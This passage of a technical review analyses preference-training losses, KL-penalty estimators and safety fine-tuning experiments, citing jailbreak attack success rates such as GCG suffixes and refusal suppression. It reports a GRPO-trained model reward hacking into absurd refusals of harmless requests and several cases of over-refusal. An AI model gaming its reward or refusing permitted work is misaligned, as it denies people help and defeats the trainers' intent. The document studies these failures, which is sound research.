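The derivation treats the hidden embeddings as freely adjustable, which real networks don't allow, so an experiment tested the CHES score directly. It trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, with each group drawn from a different part of the CHES ranking. The probability of the preferred responses fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits separating the two responses in a pair did not predict these changes.

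The safety experiment used two chat models that already refused most dangerous requests. For each request in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe prompts, each model wrote two responses, and a judge model marked refusals as better. In over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. DPO training on these pairs produced far fewer refusals, when it should have produced more.

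| Model | Refusal rate before DPO (%) | After DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4 | 33.4 |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Training only on pairs of refusals reduced refusals, as did training only on pairs of compliant answers. Training on just the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores increased the refusal rate. Most low-scoring pairs contained one refusal and one compliant answer.

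### Two arguments that some decrease is normal

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues reply in *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) that a falling likelihood is partly a matter of arithmetic. The average implicit reward over the reference model's own responses is

E_ref[β log(π/π_ref)] = −β·KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, averaged over responses sampled from the reference model, starts at zero and must become negative once the two models differ. Developers commonly prepare the reference model by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. If that step works perfectly, the preferred responses are typical samples from the reference model, so their average log-probability has to fall during preference training. In a summarization experiment, the implicit rewards, which are proportional to this log-ratio, declined for both preferred and rejected responses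 when this fine-tuning came first. Without it, the implicit rewards of the preferred responses stayed above zero.

The identity explains a modest decline in average log-probability. In the two-response example with β = 1, the average falls by 0.22 even though refusals rise from 50% to 80%. The identity doesn't explain why refusals would become rarer, since a policy that fitted those preferences would refuse more. Displacement also doesn't require prior fine-tuning, as Razin and colleagues also found it in base models without that step.

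Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, offer another explanation for why preferred responses become less likely. They normalize the ratio π/π_ref so that it sums to one over all responses, and treat the result as a distribution representing what the policy has learned. If this distribution has high entropy, they argue, training spreads the policy's probability more evenly. Preferred responses tend to already have high probability under the reference model, so this spreading makes them less likely. They expect this effect with instruction data in which preferences reflect many qualities at once, such as style, helpfulness and safety.

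Their measurements on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fit this account. On UltraFeedback, the estimated entropy of the learned distribution was 464 to 696 nats, depending on β, compared with 375 for the reference model, and the probability of preferred responses fell during DPO training. They also built a variant of DPO that raises the preferred response's probability without ever raising the rejected one's. It generally did worse than DPO on open-ended instructions but better on factual questions, which suggests that some displacement is useful.

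However, the link between entropy and smoothing rests on a qualitative argument, and the entropy estimates are rough. Won and colleagues note that one of them may be an outlier caused by unstable measurement. Smoothing alone also wouldn't turn "No" into "Yes", and DPO doesn't always smooth the policy. In Kim and colleagues' dialogue experiments, DPO lowered the entropy of the model's responses from 3.51 to 2.80.

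### Sampling noise or shared parameters

Noisy gradients can't be the main cause of displacement. In the one-prompt experiments, every training step used the same pair, so the gradient had no sampling noise, yet the preferred word lost up to 0.96 of its probability. Displacement doesn't require an infinite target margin either, because IPO produced similar results.

Shared parameters are necessary, at least with one pair per prompt. Suppose instead that each response had its own score, which training could adjust without affecting any other. A small DPO step of size η would raise the preferred score by η and lower the rejected one by η. After renormalizing, the log-probability of the preferred response would change by

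η·(1 − π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)),

which is never negative. The preferred response can lose probability only because the same step also changes the scores of other responses. The geometry of the embeddings determines which responses gain.

Sampling error in the labels may still be a large part of what pushes responses apart. When two refusals are equally good, a single label is effectively random, but DPO treats it as a unanimous preference and widens the margin between them. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke ties between responses of the same type at random, so widening the margin did damage even when the labels carried no information. The statistics predict this overfitting of margins, and shared parameters turn it into a loss of refusals. Repeating the experiment with several random labels per pair would test how much sampling error contributes.

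### Estimating the KL penalty

In on-policy training, the policy learns from its own latest responses, and the penalty on drift is an explicit estimate of a divergence. Errors in that estimate can reach the policy directly. With ρ = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x) for a response y sampled from the policy, the three common estimators of KL(π ‖ π_ref) are

K1 = −ln ρ, K2 = ½(ln ρ)² and K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ.

K1 is the definition of KL applied to one sample. It is correct on average but often negative. K3 adds ρ − 1 to K1. This term averages zero over the policy's responses, so K3 is also correct on average, and it is never negative. K2 is biased, but it is close to the true value when the policy and the reference model are similar. The table gives the average and standard deviation of a single-sample estimate for two policies, each compared with a reference model that refuses half the time.

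| Estimator | Policy refuses 80% (true KL 0.193) | Policy refuses 99.9% (true KL 0.685) |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.193 ± 0.55 | 0.685 ± 0.22 |
| K2 | 0.172 ± 0.12 | 0.259 ± 0.60 |
| K3 | 0.193 ± 0.20 | 0.685 ± 15.6 |

Practitioners choose K3 for its low variance, but this advantage disappears once the policy has almost stopped producing outputs that the reference model produces often. K3 then averages a density ratio that is usually about ½ but occasionally 500, and the exponential variance theorem applies.

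A good estimate of KL can still have the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes the value of the estimate for each response and how often each response occurs. Automatic differentiation accounts for only the first effect when the estimate is added to the loss, and training accounts for only the second when the estimate enters the reward as a fixed number. Tang and Munos (2025) worked out the consequences for the loss in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches the same conclusions. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) also analyzed placing the estimate in the reward in *A Comedy of Estimators*, and trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on math problems with K1 and K3 in the loss and in the reward. The gradients in this table are for one-token responses.

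| Estimator and position | Average gradient is that of | Shah and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward | KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended | Stable |
| K1 in loss | Nothing (it averages zero) | Unstable |
| K2 in loss | KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended | Not tested |
| K3 in reward | KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_ref ‖ π) | Collapsed |
| K3 in loss | KL(π_ref ‖ π) | Stable |

Putting the K1 estimator in the loss is close to a controlled experiment on variance, because it adds noise but no penalty, so training should otherwise behave as if there were no KL term. In this setup, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became unstable at three of the four penalty strengths tested, while Qwen2.5-7B was more robust. These results are better evidence that estimator noise alone can destabilize training than any measurement from DPO training.

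K3 in the reward fails for a different reason. The subtracted term, KL(π_ref ‖ π), rewards the policy for abandoning responses that the reference model gives. For the policy that refuses 99.9% of the time, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is 0.685 and KL(π_ref ‖ π) is 2.76, so the penalty becomes a bonus of about 2.1. Every run with this setup collapsed partly or completely, which Shah and colleagues attribute to both bias and high variance.

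K3 in the loss is also biased. It still pulls the policy toward the reference model, but it leads to a different optimum. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, the policy at the intended optimum refuses about a million times for every time it complies, while the reversed penalty leads to odds of only 28 to one. Tang and Munos found little practical difference when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stayed close to its reference, but a large one when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion. In that second experiment, K3 in the loss barely reduced the intended KL, while the correct gradient reduced it steadily.

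For longer responses, even a correct gradient for each token's KL is incomplete, because an early token affects which tokens come later. Including this effect sped up the imitation. Subtracting the average log-ratio of the other responses in the batch, which reduces variance without adding bias, also sped it up.

Shah and colleagues compared the two stable setups and found that K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the average relative gain for Qwen was 6% on math problems and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, it was 16% on math and 4% on science. In asynchronous training, slightly outdated copies of the policy generate the responses. Both setups also stabilized this kind of training in cases where it was unstable without a KL term.

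Using K3 in the loss does not always work. In experiments on diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right, *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that only K2 gave stable and effective learning. With K1 in the loss, the KL estimate became strongly negative and the gradient norm grew out of control. K3 may have failed because that work optimizes whole sequences, whose density ratios can be enormous, whereas Shah and colleagues computed K3 for each token separately.

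### Stabilizers in published recipes

A common addition to DPO is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred response, −log π(y_w|x). This term discourages displacement because lowering the probabilities of both responses together now increases the loss. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, it prevented the fall in refusals, though filtering by CHES score raised refusals more. They think displacement is often benign in general instruction training, where DPO has worked well without such a fix.

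Length normalization deals with a different problem. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, uses each response's average log-probability per token and requires the preferred response to lead by a target margin γ:

L_SimPO = −E[log σ((β/|y_w|)·log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|)·log π(y_l|x) − γ)].

Making every token 5% more likely raises the log-probability of a 200-token response by 9.8 and that of a 20-token response by 1.0. Dividing by length makes both increases 0.049, so long responses no longer dominate the margin. But the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses can still fall together, so normalization alone doesn't prevent displacement. When Kim and colleagues combined SimPO with BPO, they kept the clip on small ratios and also capped large ratios at 30 for Mistral-7B and 100 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

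On-policy recipes differ in where they put the KL penalty. The older RLHF recipe adds it to the reward. GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, puts the K3 estimator of the KL in the loss. Tang and Munos regard similar code in two open-source projects, TRL and Open Instruct, as a bug whose regularizing effect is accidental. Shah and colleagues recommend returning to the K1 estimator in the reward as the default.

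## Comparisons of losses in safety fine-tuning

If preference losses are divergence estimators, the choice of divergence should affect how well safety training works. The clearest tests keep the data and starting model fixed and change only the loss. Haldar and colleagues ran two sets of such experiments and found that results differed greatly between losses. But two losses that estimate the same divergence sometimes differed as much as losses that estimate different ones.

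### Four losses on five models

In 2025, Haldar and colleagues compared KLDO, their KL-based loss, with DPO, KTO and BCO. They expected KL to suit safety training because it is the most sensitive to large differences between distributions, while the divergence behind DPO levels off. According to a summary of the paper, Haldar and colleagues tested five models of up to 7 billion parameters. KLDO had the best average rank (1.4), BCO came second (1.6) and DPO came last (3.8). These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

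| Loss | AdvBench attack success (%) | SALAD attack success (%) | ToxiGen accuracy (%) | Overall robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.62 | 59.13 | 45.91 | 5.59 |
| KTO | 0.96 | 56.90 | 53.48 | 41.83 |
| BCO | 0.58 | 45.42 | 53.83 | 76.01 |
| KLDO | 0.19 | 49.78 | 56.97 | 92.04 |

AdvBench and SALAD are collections of harmful requests, and attack success is the share of requests that the model does not refuse. ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognize hateful statements.

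The evidence that KLDO beats BCO is weak. AdvBench has 520 requests, so the attack success rates amount to one successful attack for KLDO, three for BCO, five for KTO and 24 for DPO. On SALAD, BCO did better than KLDO. Their average ranks over five models, 1.4 for KLDO and 1.6 for BCO, are totals of 7 and 8, so swapping the two on a single model would have put BCO first. The evidence that both beat KTO and DPO is more convincing. KLDO's robustness also came with no visible loss of helpfulness on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two tests of chat quality.

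### Separation of safe and harmful prompts

Haldar and colleagues also measured how far apart safe and harmful prompts lie inside the model. They represent each prompt by the hidden state at its last token and calculate the Bhattacharyya distance between the safe and harmful clusters. For distributions p and q, this distance is

D_B = −ln Σ √(p·q),

which is zero if the clusters coincide and grows as their overlap shrinks. For two normal clusters with the same spread, it equals d²/8, where d is the number of standard deviations between their centers.

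Before safety training, D_B was 1.16 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2.48 for Qwen2.5-7B. If the clusters were normally distributed, a simple dividing line would misclassify about 6% of prompts in the smaller model and 1% in the larger one, so most harmful prompts were already separable from safe ones in both models. In the 2025 experiments, training raised D_B to between 4 and 12 for the smaller model. The 2025 paper's classification theorem guarantees only better-than-even recovery of safety labels, so it doesn't explain why the clusters move so far apart.

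Haldar and colleagues found that models with greater separation tended to have lower attack success, with a correlation of −0.82 on SALAD, according to the summary. Their 2026 results, which include 22 trained versions of each of two models, show similar correlations of about −0.75 for the 7-billion-parameter model and −0.73 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

But separation can be a poor predictor of an individual model's safety. Two versions of the smaller model had nearly identical distances, 12.48 and 12.42, but attack success on SALAD was 9.9% for one and 62.7% for the other. A model can distinguish harmful requests from safe ones and still comply with the harmful ones. The correlation may arise simply because stronger training on this kind of data both moves the clusters apart and produces more refusals.

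### Compliance–refusal data

The training data mattered more than the choice between KLDO and BCO. In compliance–refusal data, every pair contains one refusal and one compliant answer. Training with KLDO on this data instead of ordinary preference data raised overall robustness from 60.8 to 92.0 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 31.1 to 95.0 on Llama 3.2. Separation rose from 3.34 to 9.19 on Qwen and from 4.53 to 5.75 on Llama. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding that pairs of two refusals can make a model refuse less.

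In safety data, the preferred and rejected responses to a given prompt almost never overlap, because one group refuses and the other complies. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon are therefore close to their upper limits, and KL is extremely large. An unconstrained critic would have no finite optimum under any of these losses. The experiments therefore compare how hard, and for how long, each loss keeps pushing the two groups apart, and only weakly test how accurately it estimates a divergence.

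These comparisons are also a weak test of the variance theorem. The exponential in the KL loss is large only when a rejected response has a high implicit reward, and the exponential in the reverse KL loss is large only when a preferred response has a low one. Both exponentials shrink as training separates refusals from compliance.

### Nine losses on two models

In 2026, Haldar and colleagues trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models on the same compliance–refusal dataset. They compared DPO, KTO and BCO with six versions of their general loss, FDO, each using a different divergence. This time the AdvBench requests included suffixes optimized by GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply.

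| Loss | Separation, 7B | GCG attack success, 7B (%) | SALAD attack success, 7B (%) | Robustness, 7B | Robustness, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDO, chi-squared | 17.33 | 0.0 | 16.2 | 84.0 | 60.9 |
| FDO, reverse KL | 14.34 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| FDO, total variation | 13.46 | 11.6 | 39.0 | 69.3 | 57.4 |
| FDO, squared Hellinger | 10.89 | 11.5 | 38.7 | 65.2 | 74.8 |
| BCO | 8.53 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 59.0 | 55.9 |
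| FDO, Jensen–Shannon | 9.14 | 16.7 | 54.0 | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| FDO, KL | 8.29 | 22.1 | 56.5 | 53.7 | 47.3 |
| KTO | 5.99 | 21.3 | 68.4 | 46.3 | 37.3 |
| DPO | 5.77 | 37.2 | 78.9 | 37.5 | 27.6 |

At both model sizes, reverse KL ranked in the top two, and KL, KTO and DPO took the last three places, in that order. The ranks of the other losses varied much more. For example, chi-squared came first on the larger model and fourth on the smaller one.

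The robustness score averages four numbers: separation (scaled 0 to 100), ToxiGen accuracy, and 100 minus each of the two attack success rates. Including separation favors losses that move the clusters apart, whether or not this changes the model's behavior. Without it, reverse KL (82.1) overtakes chi-squared (80.2) on the larger model. ToxiGen adds little information. It has only two possible answers, and accuracy with these nine losses never exceeded 60% on the larger model or 52% on the smaller one.

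None of the nine losses damaged general ability much. The average score on tests of knowledge, instruction following and reasoning ranged from 47.1 to 48.8 on the larger model. Reverse KL had the lowest average on that model but the highest on the smaller one. These tests would detect a model that refuses everything, but not one that refuses harmless questions because they resemble dangerous ones. Such over-refusal could make a loss look better in the robustness table.

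### Two losses for one divergence

The results give one number per loss and model, without error bars or repeated runs. Comparing losses that estimate the same divergence provides a rough check on whether a difference is meaningful.

BCO and the Jensen–Shannon version of FDO differ only in BCO's shift δ. BCO's overall score was 1.1 points higher on the 7-billion-parameter model and 5.2 points lower on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Scores on individual benchmarks differed by up to 9 points. On the smaller model, the overall gap came entirely from separation, because the other three scores averaged 61.0 for both losses. A five-point difference in robustness is therefore not good evidence that one divergence is better than another.

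KTO and the total variation version of FDO also share a divergence, but they differed by 23 points on the larger model and 20 on the smaller one. This gap is about as large as reverse KL's lead over BCO, so the implementation of a loss can matter as much as its divergence. One possible cause is KTO's reference point z₀, which FDO lacks and which limited KTO's estimate in the earlier two-response example. These runs also used batches of only four examples, which would make any batch estimate of z₀ very noisy.

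Saturation is one of several possible explanations for DPO's last place in both studies. It is the one Haldar and colleagues give, and DPO does saturate sooner than BCO. If the preferred response has an implicit reward of 2.5 and the rejected one −2.5, BCO gives each response a weight of 0.076, while DPO, with a margin of 5, gives the pair a weight of only 0.007. But saturation can't explain the whole ranking, because the total variation loss saturates in both directions and still scored higher than BCO on both models.

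Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, also concluded from a gradient analysis that DPO's loss is poorly suited to learning refusals. Their method splits the objective into two parts, one of which trains the model to refuse robustly.

The 2026 comparison trained all the losses with the same learning rate and a β of 0.1. This is a fair way to test default settings, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence. The same β can produce very different final policies under different divergences, so a loss may look more robust because it moved the model further from the reference model in the same number of steps. Comparing the losses at equal KL from the reference model would separate the effect of the divergence from the effect of distance, but the study doesn't report this KL.

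Neither study measured the variance of its divergence estimates or gradients, so it is unclear whether noise contributed to KL's low score. Any harm from exponential averages should be easier to see with small batches, yet the reverse KL loss did very well with batches of four. This is evidence that an exponential in the loss need not ruin safety training on well-separated data.

### Why KL fell behind BCO

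The KL loss of 2026 is not KLDO but the conjugate form, −E₊[r̂] + E₋[e^(r̂−1)], which balances preferred and rejected responses differently.

At the start of training, when every implicit reward is zero, KLDO makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely with equal total weight. The conjugate loss gives preferred responses a weight of 1 but rejected ones only e^(−1), or 0.37. Once the rejected responses have an implicit reward of −2, their weight under the conjugate loss falls to 0.05, while their total weight under KLDO stays at about 1. The conjugate loss therefore mainly makes preferred responses more likely, much like supervised fine-tuning. That could leave the model vulnerable to attacks that elicit compliant answers. The reverse KL loss, which did far better, keeps a constant weight of 1 on rejected responses.

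The change in benchmarks may also explain part of why KL fell further behind in 2026, but not all of it. For the three losses in both studies, attack success on AdvBench rose from under 5% in 2025 to between 30% and 86% in 2026 on the smaller model, so the newer version of the test was much harder. Harder AdvBench prompts can't explain why KL also fell further behind on SALAD, which both studies used. KLDO's attack success there was 4 points higher than BCO's in 2025, and the conjugate loss's was 25 points higher than BCO's in 2026.

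The change of form is a plausible cause of KL's decline, but other differences between the studies may also contribute. BCO's attack success on SALAD changed by 10 points between them, with the same model size and type of data. Confirming the cause would require running KLDO and the conjugate loss with the same settings, and the 2026 comparison does not include KLDO.

KL's low rank is also evidence against the original argument for choosing it. If sensitivity to large differences were the main advantage, KL should have beaten squared Hellinger, which is bounded. Instead, squared Hellinger scored 12 points higher than KL on the larger model and 28 points higher on the smaller one.

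### Learned rewards and blanket refusal

Haldar and colleagues also trained the same Qwen2.5 models on their own responses, using GRPO and f-GRPO. Safety responses can't be checked against a correct answer, so a small reward model trained on human preferences scored them. A third group of runs used f-HAL, the hybrid of f-GRPO and FDO, with equal weight on each. The table gives robustness scores.

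| Divergence | FDO, 7B | Hybrid, 7B | f-GRPO, 7B | FDO, 1.5B | Hybrid, 1.5B | f-GRPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger | 65.2 | 64.3 | 45.2 | 74.8 | 72.3 | 37.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 57.8 | 64.8 | 47.0 | 61.2 | 55.8 | 23.0 |
| KL | 53.7 | 59.1 | 35.9 | 47.3 | 49.1 | 33.7 |
| Chi-squared | 84.0 | 76.6 | 65.8 | 60.9 | 59.1 | 23.2 |
| Reverse KL | 80.6 | 86.0 | 49.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 35.0 |
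| Total variation | 69.3 | 81.1 | 30.7 | 57.4 | 58.3 | 22.2 |

GRPO scored 32.1 on the larger model and 12.3 on the smaller one. f-GRPO beat it in 11 of 12 comparisons, but always did worse than FDO with the same divergence. The labeled pairs evidently provided a better signal than the reward model.

Haldar and colleagues describe the failure of GRPO as reward hacking. In their example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO correctly refused to generate fake credit card numbers, but also refused to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. The hybrid model refused the first request and answered the second. GRPO also reduced the smaller model's instruction-following score to 2.5%, compared with at least 25% for every other method.

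A model that refused every request should resist nearly every attack, but attack success against the smaller GRPO model was 98% with GCG and 97% on SALAD. One possible explanation is that the scorer looks for stock refusal phrases and may miss this model's unusual wording. Its refusal in the example begins "I am not providing any content or information". Another is that the model refuses some kinds of prompts and complies with others. The example shows that GRPO can produce absurd refusals, but the attack scores of the GRPO models need checking before anyone treats them as a measure of harmful behavior.

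The hybrid loss largely prevented the collapse, but it is less clear whether it improves on FDO. It scored higher than FDO for four of six divergences on the larger model and two of six on the smaller one. The largest gain was 12 points, for total variation on the larger model, but the score for chi-squared fell by 7 points on the same model. Haldar and colleagues suggest that larger models can make better use of exploration, but this is still a guess because the experiments covered only two model sizes, with single runs.

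f-GRPO did better on mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Haldar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models of both sizes on three datasets and tested each on five benchmarks. They ranked eight models in each setting: the base model, GRPO and six versions of f-GRPO. Averaging the published ranks over all six settings gives 3.0 for Jensen–Shannon, 3.4 for reverse KL, 3.6 for chi-squared, 3.9 for squared Hellinger, 4.3 for KL and for total variation, and 4.9 for GRPO. f-GRPO had a better rank than GRPO in 30 of 36 comparisons.

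Ranks exaggerate small differences. After training the 7-billion-parameter model on the LIMR dataset, accuracy on the 500-problem MATH500 test was 68.1% with GRPO and 68.7–69.5% with f-GRPO. Two of the other benchmarks come from the AIME, a high-school competition with 30 problems a year, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points. The consistency across settings suggests a real but small improvement. The best divergence for mathematics was Jensen–Shannon, which was mediocre in the safety experiments. f-GRPO also weights responses by their rewards and sampling probabilities, which may account for some of its advantage over GRPO.

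### A safety margin from density ratios

Datasets that reward helpfulness can teach harmful behavior, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the most dangerous one. One remedy is to label each response as safe (s = 0) or unsafe (s = 1) and subtract a penalty C from the reward of unsafe responses:

r_safe(x,y) = r(x,y) − C·s(x,y).

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive a family of losses from this reward. The ideal policy is now proportional to π_ref·exp((r − C·s)/β), so its reward margin is

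m = r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) − C(s_w − s_l).

The raters compared only helpfulness, so the Bradley–Terry model applies to the original reward r. Solving for the difference in r and maximizing the likelihood of the raters' choices gives

L_SafeDPO = −E[log σ(m + C(s_w − s_l))].

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had already proposed this loss in *SafeDPO*. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it was originally a heuristic extension of DPO, and in their framework it is the logistic case. Other members of the family replace the logistic loss with another Bregman loss, as BPO did for ordinary preferences, and use R = e^(−m − C(s_w − s_l)) as the model's density ratio. As with BPO, the choice of loss does not change the ideal policy.

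Suppose 80% of raters find the compliant answer more helpful than the refusal, and the reference model produces each answer half the time. With β = 1 and no penalty, the ideal policy complies four times for every refusal. With a penalty of C = 5, it refuses about 37 times for every time it complies, since e⁵/4 ≈ 37.

When C is large and a pair has an unsafe winner and a safe loser, R is close to zero and the logistic loss has almost no gradient. With C = 30, the starting weight on such a pair is about 10^(−13). Nguyen and colleagues therefore swap the labels before training in pairs where the raters preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, and drop pairs in which both responses are unsafe. Kim and colleagues had introduced the same kind of swap for SafeDPO.

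After the swap, the safe response is preferred in every mixed pair, so the labels are unanimous and an infinite margin minimizes the loss. The proof that the loss recovers the ideal policy for a given penalty C applies to the original data, not the modified data used in training. An infinite margin is acceptable if the aim is never to produce an unsafe response, but C then no longer sets the final balance between safety and helpfulness. It mostly determines how long each mixed pair strongly affects training, because in SafeDPO the pair's weight stays near its maximum until the margin approaches C.

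BSO's preferred version uses the SBA weights from the earlier experiments on ratio matching, (R^(1+λ) + R^(−λ))/4. Its main settings are C = 30 and λ = 0.2. At the start of training, a pair of safe responses has a weight of 0.5, while a mixed pair has R = e³⁰ and a weight of about 10¹⁵. Nguyen and colleagues cap the overall size of the gradient, which limits the size of the update, but unless the code also caps R, a mixed pair would make the contribution of every safe pair in its batch negligible. In SafeDPO, the weight on a mixed pair can't exceed 1.

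Nguyen and colleagues tested eight values of C and six of λ on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. Performance was best at C = 30 and λ = 0.2. It fell when C reached 40, and both helpfulness and safety collapsed when λ reached 0.6. They attribute this to overweighting the safety signal, but numerical overflow could also explain both declines. The starting weight of a mixed pair is about e^(C(1+λ))/4, and the exponent is 48 in both cases. Calculating a gradient norm involves squaring such weights, which gives about 3 × 10⁴⁰, while the largest number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 3 × 10³⁸. Logged gradient norms would show whether overflow occurred.

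The main comparison used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs with helpfulness and safety labels. Nguyen and colleagues trained the Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, and compared BSO with supervised fine-tuning, SafeDPO and two multi-stage methods, Safe RLHF and SACPO. Separate 7-billion-parameter models scored helpfulness and harmlessness. BSO had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness on both models, with a larger advantage on the smaller model. In the sweep over C, it was only slightly ahead of SafeDPO in harmlessness. On the Llama model, DeepSeek-V4 as judge also gave BSO the highest scores for both.

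These results are promising but don't show that a better density-ratio estimator produced the improvement. Nguyen and colleagues chose BSO's settings after a search and don't describe a similar search for each baseline. They report neither repeated runs nor gradient variance. They also tested every method on prompts from the same dataset as its training data. They warn that stronger safety optimization may increase refusals of harmless requests. Measuring this would require a separate set of harmless prompts.

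## How much preference data is needed, and from which model

The lower bounds on sample size allow for cases in which preference training needs millions of examples. Yet developers have trained models to refuse harmful requests with only a few hundred examples. Experiments that vary the amount and source of the data help explain why so few can be enough.

### Safety as the dataset grows

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference pairs. They trained three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, mostly refusals. Without the safety examples, the smaller LLaMA model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harm began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. With 2,000, the model was overcautious on more than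 half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The tests used plain requests, not jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

The best curve of DPO results against dataset size comes from Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?* They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and attacked it with refusal suppression, a jailbreak that discourages the model from refusing. One series of runs used the original dataset, and the other used only the pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Before training, the attack succeeded 34.9% of the time.

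| Number of pairs | Attack success, original data (%) | Attack success, filtered data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6 | 33.9 |
| 500 | 33.3 | 28.8 |
| 1,000 | 31.4 | 24.0 |
| 2,000 | 26.3 | 12.8 |
| 5,000 (filtered: 5,406) | 25.0 | 0.3 |
| 20,000 | 16.3 | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9 | – |

With the original data, each doubling beyond 1,000 pairs lowered attack success by about 3.6 points on average. With the filtered data, 5,406 pairs nearly eliminated it. The full dataset includes those pairs, so adding the other 57,688 raised attack success, even though training ran for nearly 12 times as many steps. This is consistent with Razin and colleagues' results on pairs in which both responses are refusals.

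The poor results with 100 pairs may be due to too little training as much as too little data. Guan and colleagues used batches of 256 pairs and two epochs at every size, so training on 100 pairs took only about two updates, compared with just over 40 for 5,406 pairs. Bianchi and colleagues' models received up to about 600 updates, because the safety examples were part of a much larger dataset. Training on 100 pairs for 40 updates would distinguish between these explanations.

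Some of the small model's improvement also came from refusing more prompts in general. After training on the filtered pairs, its refusal rate on harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, rose from 48% to 69%. But for Llama-3.1-8B, training on filtered pairs reduced attack success to zero while over-refusal fell slightly, from 10.8% to 8.8%.

Other experiments found diminishing returns. In *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), which trained a model on text and images, the average safety score rose from 87.9 with 1,000 pairs to 95.9 with 20,000, but only to 96.9 with the full dataset of more than 50,000. Over-refusal peaked at 8.9 with 20,000 pairs and then fell to 6.3. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into training on math problems. A small number of examples from one dataset greatly reduced attack success, but adding more sometimes raised it again, possibly because the examples covered too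 few kinds of risk.

The mix of data often matters more than the number of examples. During the development of *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese model, a large increase in refusal examples cut the share of general data from 49% to 10.6% and nearly doubled over-refusal. Restoring the share of general data fixed most of the problem. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) points out that Bianchi and colleagues' data contained no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Their results therefore do not show that 2,000 examples is a general limit. The order of the data can also matter more than its quantity. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the harmful response rate on unfamiliar prompts was 58.5% after DPO on 45,175 pairs, but 24.4% after training in stages on half of those pairs.

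### Telling responses apart and measuring the distance

These results don't contradict the exponential lower bounds, because learning to tell refusals from harmful answers is much easier than measuring how far apart they are. Suppose one of N candidate rules classifies responses perfectly, and training finds any rule that fits all n labeled examples. A standard result in learning theory says that, with probability 1 − δ, the rule's error rate on new examples of the same kind is at most

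(ln N + ln(1/δ))/n.

With a million candidate rules and 500 examples, the error rate is at most 3.4% at 95% confidence. The bound does not depend on the divergence between the two kinds of response.

Estimating the density ratio can take many more samples than learning to classify responses. Suppose a single number describes each response, and this number is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in each group, with means 6 apart. The KL divergence is 18 nats, and e^18 is about 66 million. Ten samples from each group almost never overlap, and a threshold midway between them typically misclassifies fewer than 1% of new samples. But because the samples don't overlap, the logistic loss keeps falling as the classifier gets steeper, and the estimated density ratio goes to zero on one side of the threshold and infinity on the other. The samples are unlikely to overlap until each group has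 several hundred.

A model can behave well on plain requests even if its ratio is very inaccurate. A model whose log-odds of refusing are 5 complies 0.7% of the time, and one whose log-odds are 20 complies about twice in a billion attempts. An ordinary test would barely distinguish the two. But if a jailbreak lowers the log-odds by 10, the first model complies 99.3% of the time and the second 0.005%. The size of the log-odds therefore matters under attack, which may be one reason why a few hundred examples helped with plain requests but DPO needed thousands of pairs to resist refusal suppression.

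Refusals are also easy to sample from the reference model. The hard cases in coverage theory involve good responses that the reference model almost never gives. If a model already refuses a request one time in ten, always refusing requires a density ratio of only 10, a drift of 2.3 nats. The three models in Guan and colleagues' main comparison complied with only 2.8% of plain harmful requests before DPO, so training mostly had to extend refusal to new situations.

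### Early and late tokens

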